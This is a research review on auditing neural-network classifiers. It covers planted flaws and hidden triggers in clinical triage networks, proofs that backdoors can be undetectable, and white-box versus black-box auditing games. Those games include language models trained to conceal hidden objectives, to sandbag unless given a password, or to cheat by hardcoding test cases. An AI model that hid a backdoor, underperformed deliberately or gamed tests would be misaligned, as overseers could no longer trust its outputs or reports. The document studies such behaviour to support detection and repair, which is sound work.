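The test took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. It probably caught the trigger networks because their trigger was not very rare, and it could have missed a rarer one. The count excludes 17,281 requests that the researchers drew specifically from the trigger's range, but about 300 of the remaining requests should have met the trigger's conditions by chance.

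This kind of test needs an exact specification. Here the protocol supplied one, but the few lines of code needed to implement it could have replaced the network. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge this and treat the networks as stand-ins for models whose task nobody can write down so simply. But Claude's audit also relied on the exact protocol, so the study doesn't show that an auditor could find flaws by reading the weights without one.

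### Small repairs that fail in 16-bit arithmetic

Claude's edits removed all 16 of the flaws it had found, and the median repair changed only three parameters. Fourteen repairs changed no correct decisions on the test requests. The other two, both for the shifted threshold, caused 2 and 18 unnecessary escalations. Briefly retraining the networks on 200,000 correctly labelled requests also repaired them, including all three with triggers, and took about three seconds per network. But retraining changed nearly every parameter, and a physicist can check three changed numbers much more easily than 433.

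Some repairs changed only a few weights but changed them by large amounts. The repairs for the missing-structure rule and the cord threshold adjusted units that already worked roughly as they should. To restore an ignored rule, Claude usually had to build a new detector from units that the network hardly used. The detector had to switch sharply at the threshold and outweigh the rest of the network, and some of its weights were as large as 20 million.

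Such weights can make the network fail badly if the hospital runs it in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save time and memory. The usual 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504. In two of the three jaw-rule repairs, the calculation overflowed and left the score undefined for every request. An undefined score is not above zero, so the network sent every request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist. Only 24.8% of its decisions were correct, the share of requests that should go to planning. One cap-rule repair also failed partly. Its accuracy fell to 78.5%, and nearly all its errors were missed escalations.

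All three repairs had passed the tests in ordinary arithmetic, so a repaired network needs testing in the number format of the deployed system.

### Why it is harder to clear a network than to fault it

Claude did much worse on networks with nothing wrong. The researchers gave it the three healthy networks from the main test and two from an earlier pilot, with these results:

| Healthy networks | Result |
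|---|---|
| 2 | Cleared without forcing, after 16 and 38 minutes |
| 1 | Cleared in a forced verdict that Claude called "tentative" |
| 1 | False alarm in a forced verdict |
| 1 | No verdict in two attempts |

After the false alarm, Claude changed two parameters to repair a flaw that did not exist, which made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It also missed one of the hidden triggers, so one of the four networks it passed was flawed.

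A single failing input is enough to show that a network is flawed. If the weights on the jaw inputs are close to zero, the auditor can stop looking at the other units, write a request that breaks only the jaw rule, and calculate the network's output by hand. To clear the network, the auditor has to rule out failures for every combination of the eight inputs. The 32 hidden units allow up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, activation patterns. Most of these patterns probably never occur, but showing that also takes work.

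Complexity theory describes the same asymmetry. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. If a failing input exists, a list of the units it switches on is always enough evidence, because linear programming can use that list to find a failing input quickly. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that works for every network without a failing input. A verifier could still probably settle a 433-parameter network, as Nusrat and Nusrat point out, but Claude had to do the equivalent work without a computer program.

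The test conditions caused some of its difficulty. A safety filter in Anthropic's software interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, but only one of the 23 audits of networks with ignored rules or shifted thresholds. One of the two unforced clearances also needed more output than the original limit would have allowed.

An independent study suggests that the lack of a calculator mattered too. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted an unusual relationship in some of them. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found a planted threshold in all three attempts but a planted interaction between two inputs in only one of three. In the failed attempts, it wrote that it could not do the calculations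 it had planned, and described the network's slope around a single point instead.

Astra found the relationship in all 39 attempts when it had a tool for running calculations, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra could find a group of patients whose risk a network underestimated because of biased training labels. It found the group in all six attempts with the tool, and raised one false alarm in six attempts on an unbiased network.

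These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than clearing a network for clinical use. A false alarm meant reporting an effect above a certain size where none existed, so Astra could leave small deviations unreported without penalty. Nusrat and Nusrat asked whether the network was right for every allowed request.

### The flaw that nobody planted

An audit can find a real flaw and still be incomplete, as happened with the four pilot networks. All four were trained to ignore the jaw rule, and Claude found and repaired this flaw in each. They also had a second flaw that the researchers had not intended. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks sent it to automated planning 24% to 28% of the time. Claude did not report this for any of them.

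The second flaw came from the training data. The pilot networks had learned only from nine typical kinds of request, so they had never seen many unusual combinations of inputs. On new requests of the same nine kinds, they handled every missing structure correctly. The errors appeared only when the researchers drew inputs evenly from the whole allowed range. The researchers therefore trained the networks for the main test on both kinds of data.

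Nusrat and Nusrat don't establish why Claude missed the flaw, but there is a likely explanation. The networks did use the missing-structure input, and followed the rule about three quarters of the time. No weights were suspiciously small, and no single unit switched on at the wrong point. To notice the errors, Claude would have had to add up the effects of many units for unusual combinations of inputs, which is the same work that made it hard to confirm that healthy networks had no flaws. Claude had also already found a serious flaw that explained why the network broke the protocol. The main test couldn't measure how often Claude misses a second flaw after finding a first, because each flawed network had only one planted flaw.

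### Triggers that no efficient inspection can find

The hidden triggers were difficult for a similar reason. To treat volumes between 212 and 216 cc differently from those on either side, a ReLU network needs some units to start the effect and others to end it, and each may look harmless alone. The networks had also learned the trigger imperfectly. One failed on 99.2% of the affected requests when the target contained no jawbone, but on only 1.6% when it did. An auditor who guessed the right range of volumes could still have missed the trigger by testing only requests that included jawbone.

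Better tools might find triggers like these, but no efficient tool can find certain others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain training methods, a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger in a classifier that lets someone with a secret key change the label of any input by altering it slightly. An auditor cannot detect the trigger even with all the weights and the training data, in the sense that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

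The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography. It shows that anyone who could detect the trigger efficiently could also solve a problem that experts believe is intractable. For one type of network, the problem involves high-dimensional grids called lattices and also underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For another, the problem is to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of points. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and if someone found a fast solution, the theorem would no longer show that detecting the trigger is hard for the corresponding type of network.

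The versions of the theorem that hold against an auditor with the weights also cover only networks with one hidden layer and partly random features. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a restricted class of deep networks, for which even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Their backdoor, however, lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, rather than similar inputs that it treats differently. They also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the trainer's.

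The theorem means that an auditor who inspects the weights of a network from an untrusted supplier and finds nothing cannot conclude that the network has no trigger. An exhaustive check of a 433-parameter network may still be possible, because the theorem is about how the work grows as networks get larger. The theorem also doesn't explain why Claude missed two of the three triggers in the clinical study, since those triggers came from ordinary mislabelled data.

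An auditor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees the model and a particular input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, an efficient defence exists for every class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for arbitrary programs of manageable size. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can remove a trigger without finding it when the correct labels follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The 2022 paper also suggests making the supplier prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, including its random choices, which requires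 evidence about the training as well as the finished weights.

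## Does seeing inside a model add anything to testing it from outside?

A short test program found the flaws in the clinical networks far faster than Claude did by reading their weights, which raises the question of whether auditors need access to a model's internals at all. Developers have a stake in the answer. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this statement and call it unsubstantiated in a 2024 paper that argues for wider access.

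### The case for access

The most practical argument for white-box access is that gradients make failures easier to find. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models by using gradients from open models, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones. These attacks often consist of unintelligible text that no human tester would think to type.

An auditor with full access can also attack the activations directly, without knowing which input would produce them. If we set h2 to 0.3 in the toy network at (0.6, 0.2), the score falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the label becomes B. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence than one that has only withstood attacks on its inputs. But some of the failures found this way can never occur. If each input can change by at most 0.1, for example, h2 always stays at zero, so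 no allowed input could cause the failure above.

Access to a model's internals also helps developers diagnose failures. A developer who knows only that certain inputs fail can do little except train on them, which may not fix the cause. A dishonest developer who knows the auditor's questions can correct the model's answers to those questions and nothing else.

Looking inside a model may also provide evidence about failures that no test has triggered. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. If nothing in the model's activations distinguished users who call themselves conservative from those who call themselves liberal, its later calculations could not treat them differently. Showing this would be better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users in this way than a list of neutral answers. In practice, an auditor trains a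 small classifier, called a probe, to look for the distinction, and a probe that finds nothing may be too weak to detect it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often compare interpretability tools only with one another. They would judge a tool by what it adds to simpler methods, such as prompting a model or training it a little more, and they cite a benchmark on which these methods often controlled language models better than interpretability tools did. By the same standard, a white-box tool is worth using in an audit only if it reveals more than the same effort spent on queries alone would.

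There is a theoretical reason to focus on how many queries a test needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if two models that give the same output for every input must also match on that property. Robustness, individual fairness and conformity to a written protocol are testable. Enough queries would therefore determine them, and inside access can only reduce the number needed. The reduction can be enormous, since the proof for the toy network covered infinitely many inputs. Whether a classifier reaches its answers for the right reasons is not testable in this sense, because two networks can have identical outputs and different internal calculations.

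### How many queries an explanation saves

Yadav and colleagues calculated the saving for one property, feature sensitivity. A classifier is sensitive to a feature if changing only that feature changes the label for at least one input. In their setting, the auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who returns each label with an explanation computed from the model. The auditor doesn't see the weights.

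Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If the feature changes the classifier's output in one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation, the closest input that receives a different label, can replace all these tests. Suppose a lender approves a loan if 3·income + 4·savings + 0·sex − 5 is above zero, in suitable units. An applicant with values (2, 2, 1) scores 9. Moving against the weights is the shortest way to the boundary and reaches it at (0.92, 0.56, 1). The counterfactual is just beyond this point. Income has fallen by 1.08 and savings by 1.44, in the same 3:4 ratio as their weights. Sex has not changed, so its weight is zero and it cannot affect any decision.

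This result doesn't extend to neural networks, because their scores follow one linear formula only within a region of the input space. A counterfactual that leaves sex unchanged would show nothing about other regions. Finding the closest counterfactual for a network can also require a verifier, because it is the same task as finding the smallest adversarial witness.

Decision trees are a better model of a rule with exceptions. Yadav and colleagues let the owner explain each decision by listing the conditions on its path through the tree. Take a lender with this tree:

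- Income at most 30 and debt at most 10: refuse women, approve men.
- Income at most 30 and debt above 10: refuse.
- Income above 30 and debt at most 40: approve.
- Income above 30 and debt above 40: refuse.

An auditor who wants to know whether the tree uses sex might proceed as follows:

1. The auditor asks about a woman with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. The lender approves, and the path is "income above 30, debt at most 40".
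2. The path doesn't mention sex, so the auditor picks one of its conditions at random and breaks it. With a debt of 60, the lender refuses, and the path is "income above 30, debt above 40".
3. The auditor breaks the income condition by lowering income to 20. The lender refuses, and the path is "income at most 30, debt above 10".
4. The auditor lowers the debt to 5. The lender refuses, and the path now includes "sex is female".

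The auditor would have needed one fewer query by breaking the income condition in step 2. If a change leads back to a known path, the auditor can tell without a query and tries another input. No path therefore needs more than one query, and this tree needs at most four. The published method stops once the feature appears on a path. One more query that changes only the sex is still worthwhile, because a tree can split on a feature and return the same label on both sides.

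Random testing takes much longer. If incomes and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only 3% of pairs reveal the difference between women and men, so the auditor needs 33 pairs on average to find one, and about 100 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the rule applied only to debts of at most 0.1, a 95% chance would take about 10,000 pairs. The auditor who sees paths would still need at most four queries, because a rare path takes no more queries to check than a common one.

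In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The average was much lower when Yadav and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on trees trained on real data. The feature was sex in the income and credit data, and wilderness area type in Covertype, a forest dataset.

| Dataset and maximum depth | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
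|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of this assumes an honest owner. The auditor cannot tell from the answers whether the owner is using a different model. If the labels are true and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. One type of explanation, called an anchor, is a box of inputs that supposedly share a label. Detecting an error of size Δ in this claim takes a number of samples that grows as 1/Δ², while random testing for a feature that matters in a share Δ of pairs takes a number that grows as 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects lies to ignore anchors and test at random. An auditor who has the weights can do better by computing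 the explanations independently.

### Ten labels and one tool

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured in *Pando* what internal tools add when the number of queries is fixed. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input listed ten named fields, and each tree used one to four of them. The tasks were to decide whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. The models work as classifiers with two labels, so the results bear directly on classifiers of tabular data.

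A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An auditing agent received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers, and in most conditions the output of one tool for the same inputs. One language model, GPT-5.1, turned this material into a rule, and another, GPT-4.1, applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's answers:

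| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
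| None, but with a search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradient attribution and RelP, a refined version of it, were the only internal tools that helped. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve on the ten answers alone. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the words it would predict, while circuit tracing follows contributions through an interpretable stand-in for the model. Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any internal tool when its explanations were true.

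The last row comes from a program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten answers and lets them vote on each new input. The program has no inside access, but it achieved about 45% of RelP's gain over the first row for models without explanation training, half for those with truthful explanations and 95% for those with false explanations. Part of what RelP seemed to contribute was therefore available from better use of the same ten answers, although the program does rely on knowing that the rule is a decision tree.

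RelP helped more with identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored each predicted rule with F1, which is high only if the rule names most of the relevant fields and few others. RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4% for the models without explanation training. Accuracy rose less because the agent also had to work out the thresholds, which often can't be determined from ten examples.

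To see why most tools failed, the researchers checked what the scores for each field depended on. After they accounted for which field it was and what value it had, whether the field was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for the plain gradient and 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Those scores mostly reflected that the model had read a word such as "colour", whether or not the colour affected the answer.

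Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions of a model's answer to a new input. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output gives about the answer beyond what the input, the model's earlier answers and its explanation already reveal. If I is 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points. If a truthful explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

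Inside access also helps more when queries are scarce. With three answers instead of ten, RelP's lead was about ten points for models without explanation training and for those with false explanations, and it narrowed as the number of answers grew. The agents also could not choose their inputs. An auditor who can choose them could change one input's ten fields one at a time, using 11 queries to find which of those changes alter the answer. Zhong and colleagues leave such adaptive testing to later work, so their results show that inside access adds something to random queries, but not whether it adds anything to well-chosen ones.

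### Predicting the effect of a change

Real models have no hidden decision tree to check a tool's answer against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether internal tools help an investigator predict the results of experiments on behaviour that nobody planted. It mainly studies two open language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, responding mostly to prompts from real users.

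In one example, a user asked Gemma to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma's output stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. With the parameters renamed a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had evidently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

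The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, where the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call a tool up to five times. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words).

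None of the tools helped the predictor, whose performance the study measured as the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed that chance by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results, as did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

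The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The tools did not include the gradient, the one source of information that helped in *Pando*. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter the input or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself.

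Anyone who can query the model can run the experiment, and a complete investigation with 10 to 15 edits cost about two dollars. A classifier that always gives the same label for the same input makes it even easier, since it needs only one run before the edit and one after. Karvonen and colleagues say that the result matters mainly for questions without a clean experiment, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. If a tool can't predict answers that are easy to check, its answers to these questions deserve less trust.

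Interpretability researchers often reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, not confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess that cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, each model named the cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

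### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model, and an auditor has to find it without being told what it is. All the recent games described here used language models. In one 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but we can't tell from a single game how much the internal tools contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor so that they could repeat the game with different tools. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. Whichever tools the auditor had, it could also chat with the model, and it had ten guesses at the end.

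With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool was a black-box one that used another language model to write many varied openings and had the audited model continue each one. With this tool, the success rate was 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% with a similar tool that made the audited model write the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% with one that forced the first words of its answer. All the tools that used the model's internals did worse than these three.

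The internal tools did help with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the auditor slightly worse, partly because it misused what it saw. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

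The comparison did not give every tool equal resources. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much text the auditor could write but did not count the tools' output, so a tool that ran many prompts gave the auditor extra queries outside that limit. Several internal tools, however, read activations from only 50 generic prompts.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking in a simpler game. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor guess the secret, but forcing the first words of the model's answer worked better.

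Black-box methods did much worse when the models were good at hiding their flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five language models and another tried to identify which ones deliberately underperformed in tests. Two imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the auditing team had classified only one of the five correctly. The probes pointed to one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms, partly because of the odd habits.

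The auditors were then allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, so the most useful white-box access was permission to change the models rather than read them. Some honest models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that success rates from one team and so few models are not reliable.

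These games are weak evidence about which tools work best on classifiers. The most successful black-box tools make a model write text that reveals its secret, which a classifier that only returns one of ten labels cannot do. The lesson about interpretation probably does apply to classifiers, because an auditor can misread correct information from inside one just as easily, as the people who judged attribution maps did.

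### What decides the comparison

A specification helps the black-box tester most, as the example of the clinical networks showed. Without one, the tester may see a wrong decision and not recognize that it is wrong. In that case, a tool that shows an unexpected dependence on sex or on a hospital tag gives the tester something specific to test.

In principle, inside access has an advantage in finding rare failures, because random queries seldom trigger them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques never detected a loyalty planted in language models when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, even if they knew what activated it. But many internal tools, such as attribution maps, also need an input that triggers the failure, although verifiers and feature synthesis do not.

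The value of looking inside a model also depends on whether the model's explanations of its own behavior are reliable. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers 163 language models with planted clinical biases, black-box audits succeeded much more often on models whose output readily disclosed the bias (correlation 0.79). Most classifiers return no explanation, so the best guide to them is the first column of the *Pando* results, where RelP added 4.7 percentage points.

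The size of any gain depends on the black-box method used for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues would have reported a clear benefit from internal tools if they had tested only the easiest models and compared the tools only with plain chat. But their best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the same type of model. The concolic tester's large lead over evolutionary search might also shrink against a stronger black-box method.

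## Does repairing what a tool finds repair the model?

Once a tool has found a fault, the developer can add the inputs that exposed it to the training data with correct labels and retrain the classifier. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on a smaller set of labelled examples of the failing kind takes less compute. More targeted methods search for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the errors, or edit the units that a decision-path summary identifies as responsible. All of these methods can correct the classifier's outputs on the inputs that the tool found, but they also change its outputs on inputs that nobody has checked.

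### The smallest change that corrects one witness

Suppose again that the toy network's owner requires the label A whenever x1 is larger than x2. The witness (0.85, 0.45) breaks this rule with a score of −0.1. At this input h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0.3, and these values stay the same if we edit only the output layer. With a as the weight on h1, w as the weight on h2 and c as the bias, the score is

0.4·a + 0.3·w + c

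A repair has to make this expression positive while changing a, w and c as little as possible. This is easy because the expression is linear. For example, changing w from −2 to −1.6 raises the score to 0.02, so the label becomes A.

The edit also changes the labels of other inputs. The score of (0.6, 0.51) rises from −0.03 to 0.014, which changes its label from B to A. The owner should welcome this change, because x1 is larger than x2. But the score of (0.5, 0.56) also rises, from −0.02 to 0.004, which changes its label from B to A as well, and the owner's rule gave no reason for that change.

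Two other edits give the witness the same score of 0.02. The percentages below are shares of all possible inputs, and inputs that break the rule made up 15.0% before the repair:

| Edit | Size | Inputs that still break the rule | Other inputs that change label |
|---|---|---|---|
| w from −2 to −1.6 | 0.4 | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| a from 1 to 1.3 | 0.3 | 13.7% | 0% |
| c from 0.1 to 0.22 | 0.12 | 13.2% | 2.8% |

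The smallest edit disturbs the most other inputs. Editing *a* disturbs no other inputs, because h1 is off whenever x2 is larger. All three edits leave about nine tenths of the failures in place.

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, searched for the smallest change to a single layer that corrects a label. For the output layer, linear programming is enough if the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any one weight. For an earlier layer, they treated the unknown weight changes as the inputs of a new network and used a verifier to check whether any change up to a given size corrects the label. They repeated this check with different sizes to narrow down the smallest one.

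They tried this on a digit classifier that had been trained to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images, so that its trainers could later prove they owned it. Removing one of these labels is the same task as repairing one witness. The smallest change, by the measure above, cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to an average of 87%. When they minimised the sum of all changes instead, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. One edit aimed at five secret images changed the labels of 80. Minimal changes to the weights can therefore have large effects on behaviour.

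### Repairing infinitely many inputs at once

Earlier layers are harder to repair because their weights determine both the values that units pass on and which inputs switch each unit on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy computes the values. This fixes the activation pattern, so the score is linear in the weights of any one layer. Linear programming then either finds the smallest repair to that layer or proves that none exists.

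The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Suppose we repair the witness by changing the constant in h2's sum from −1 to −1.06 in the edited copy. The original copy still switches h2 on when x1 + x2 passes 1, but at that point the edited copy gives h2 a value of −0.06 instead of 0. The score therefore jumps by 0.12, which cannot happen in an ordinary ReLU network. Verifying the repaired classifier requires a tool that can handle such jumps.

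Fixing the pattern also lets the solver repair a whole region. Wherever the score is linear, its lowest value over a shape with straight edges is at a corner, so the solver only has to constrain the corners. The owner's rule for the toy network covers a triangle, which the line x1 + x2 = 1 divides into two pieces, and the score is linear on each. The scores at their corners are c at (0, 0), a + c at (1, 0), c at (0.5, 0.5) and w + c at (1, 1). Only the score at (1, 1) is negative, at −1.9.

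The smallest total change that brings it up to zero is 1.9, which can be made by changing w from −2 to −0.1. The network then provably follows the owner's rule, but it returns A for every input except the corner (1, 1). A total change of 2.1, which sets both w and c to zero, would make the network return A exactly when x1 is larger than x2. The minimal repair misses this much better solution because the specification never requires the label B.

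### How provable repair compares with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on three networks:

- A photograph classifier with 727,626 parameters and nine classes was right on 93.6% of ordinary images but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. The repair had to correct all 752.
- A digit classifier with 88,010 parameters was right on 96.5% of clear images and 19.5% of foggy ones. The repair had to give 100 images the correct label at every level of fog between clear and foggy, which came down to constraints at 16,024 points.
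- An ACAS Xu aircraft network broke a safety property. The repair had to enforce a slightly stricter version of it on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space.

They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning, using two settings for each of the image classifiers:

| Network and method | Correct on new failing inputs | Loss on inputs outside the repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
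| Photographs, provable repair | Not tested | 5.3 points | 8 minutes |
| Photographs, fine-tuning | Not tested | 13.4 to 15.4 points | 1.4 to 2.6 hours |
| Digits, provable repair of layer 2 | 62.4% | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| Digits, fine-tuning, better setting | 79.5% | 3.2 points | 2 seconds |
| Digits, fine-tuning, worse setting | 57.2% | 31.4 points | 3 seconds |
| Aircraft, provable repair | 94.7% | 0 points | 21 seconds |
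| Aircraft, fine-tuning | 96.0% | 11.9 points | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The aircraft result is the strongest evidence for provable repair. The repair changed none of the 5,466 correct decisions that the researchers checked, while fine-tuning broke 650 of them. However, 290 of the 5,466 failures outside the repaired slices remained, so the network still violated the safety property. Earlier, Goldberger and colleagues tried to enforce a whole property on an ACAS Xu network by repeatedly repairing it, verifying it and adding any new counterexample to the list of inputs to repair. They stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair.

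On the foggy digits, fine-tuning with the better setting was the more useful repair. It corrected many more new images for a similar loss of accuracy on clear ones, though it couldn't guarantee the right label at every level of fog. The photograph result is slightly biased in favour of provable repair, because the researchers tried ten layers and reported the one that lost the least accuracy on ordinary images. A developer who chooses a layer this way needs a separate set of images to measure the lost accuracy.

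A repair can also include constraints that protect existing decisions. For Transformers, *WARP* (2026) searches for a small change to one inner layer that corrects a chosen list of failures and keeps a second list of inputs correct. The guarantees cover only the inputs on these two lists.

### Does retraining on witnesses help against other failures?

Each step of adversarial training searches for a witness against the current network, then trains the network to label it correctly. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, because each search usually takes ten gradient steps.

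Repair can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) found that an adversarial training method called ARLS raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs from 11.1% to 34.7% under the one-step gradient attack FGSM, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 87.9% to 84.7%. The results were much better for a digit classifier, whose accuracy under attack rose from less than 6% to 76.9% while its accuracy on unaltered digits fell by 1.3 points.

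Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks not used in training. For example, a model trained to resist small changes to pixel values may still misclassify a slightly warped image. Fine-tuning the model on the new attack then weakens its protection against the old one. A developer who repairs one kind of failure at a time may therefore have to repair the same failures repeatedly.

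Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by training with a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores from their values on the clean image. They prove that these distances limit how much worse the classifier can do against one attack than another, apart from a sampling error. In their tests, the penalty improved accuracy against the worst of three attacks by 5.48%.

Results for natural changes, such as blur or different lighting, are mixed. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that standard adversarial training reached 75.20% accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and that its own method, which combines knowledge from several training tasks, reached 77.76%. These figures don't show whether either method beats ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for sound recordings.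 *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes, though a later study found a stronger link when the tests covered many kinds of corruption. A developer worried about a new scanner should therefore test the repaired classifier on images from that scanner.

### Editing the units that behave differently under attack

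DeepProv, a tool by Ben Hmida and colleagues, changes the activity of chosen units but not the weights. For each input, it records the active units, their values and the connections between them as a graph. Unlike a critical decision path, the graph includes every active unit. To compare the graphs of ordinary and attacked inputs, the tool calculates how often and how strongly each unit is active, and it trains a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart. An attribution method then identifies the units and connections that the second network relied on.

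If a unit is active only under attack, DeepProv switches it off. For other suspicious units, it replaces the value with one typical of ordinary inputs. It tests each edit separately and discards those that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs more than they raise it on attacked ones. It then combines the remaining edits as long as the combined result keeps improving.

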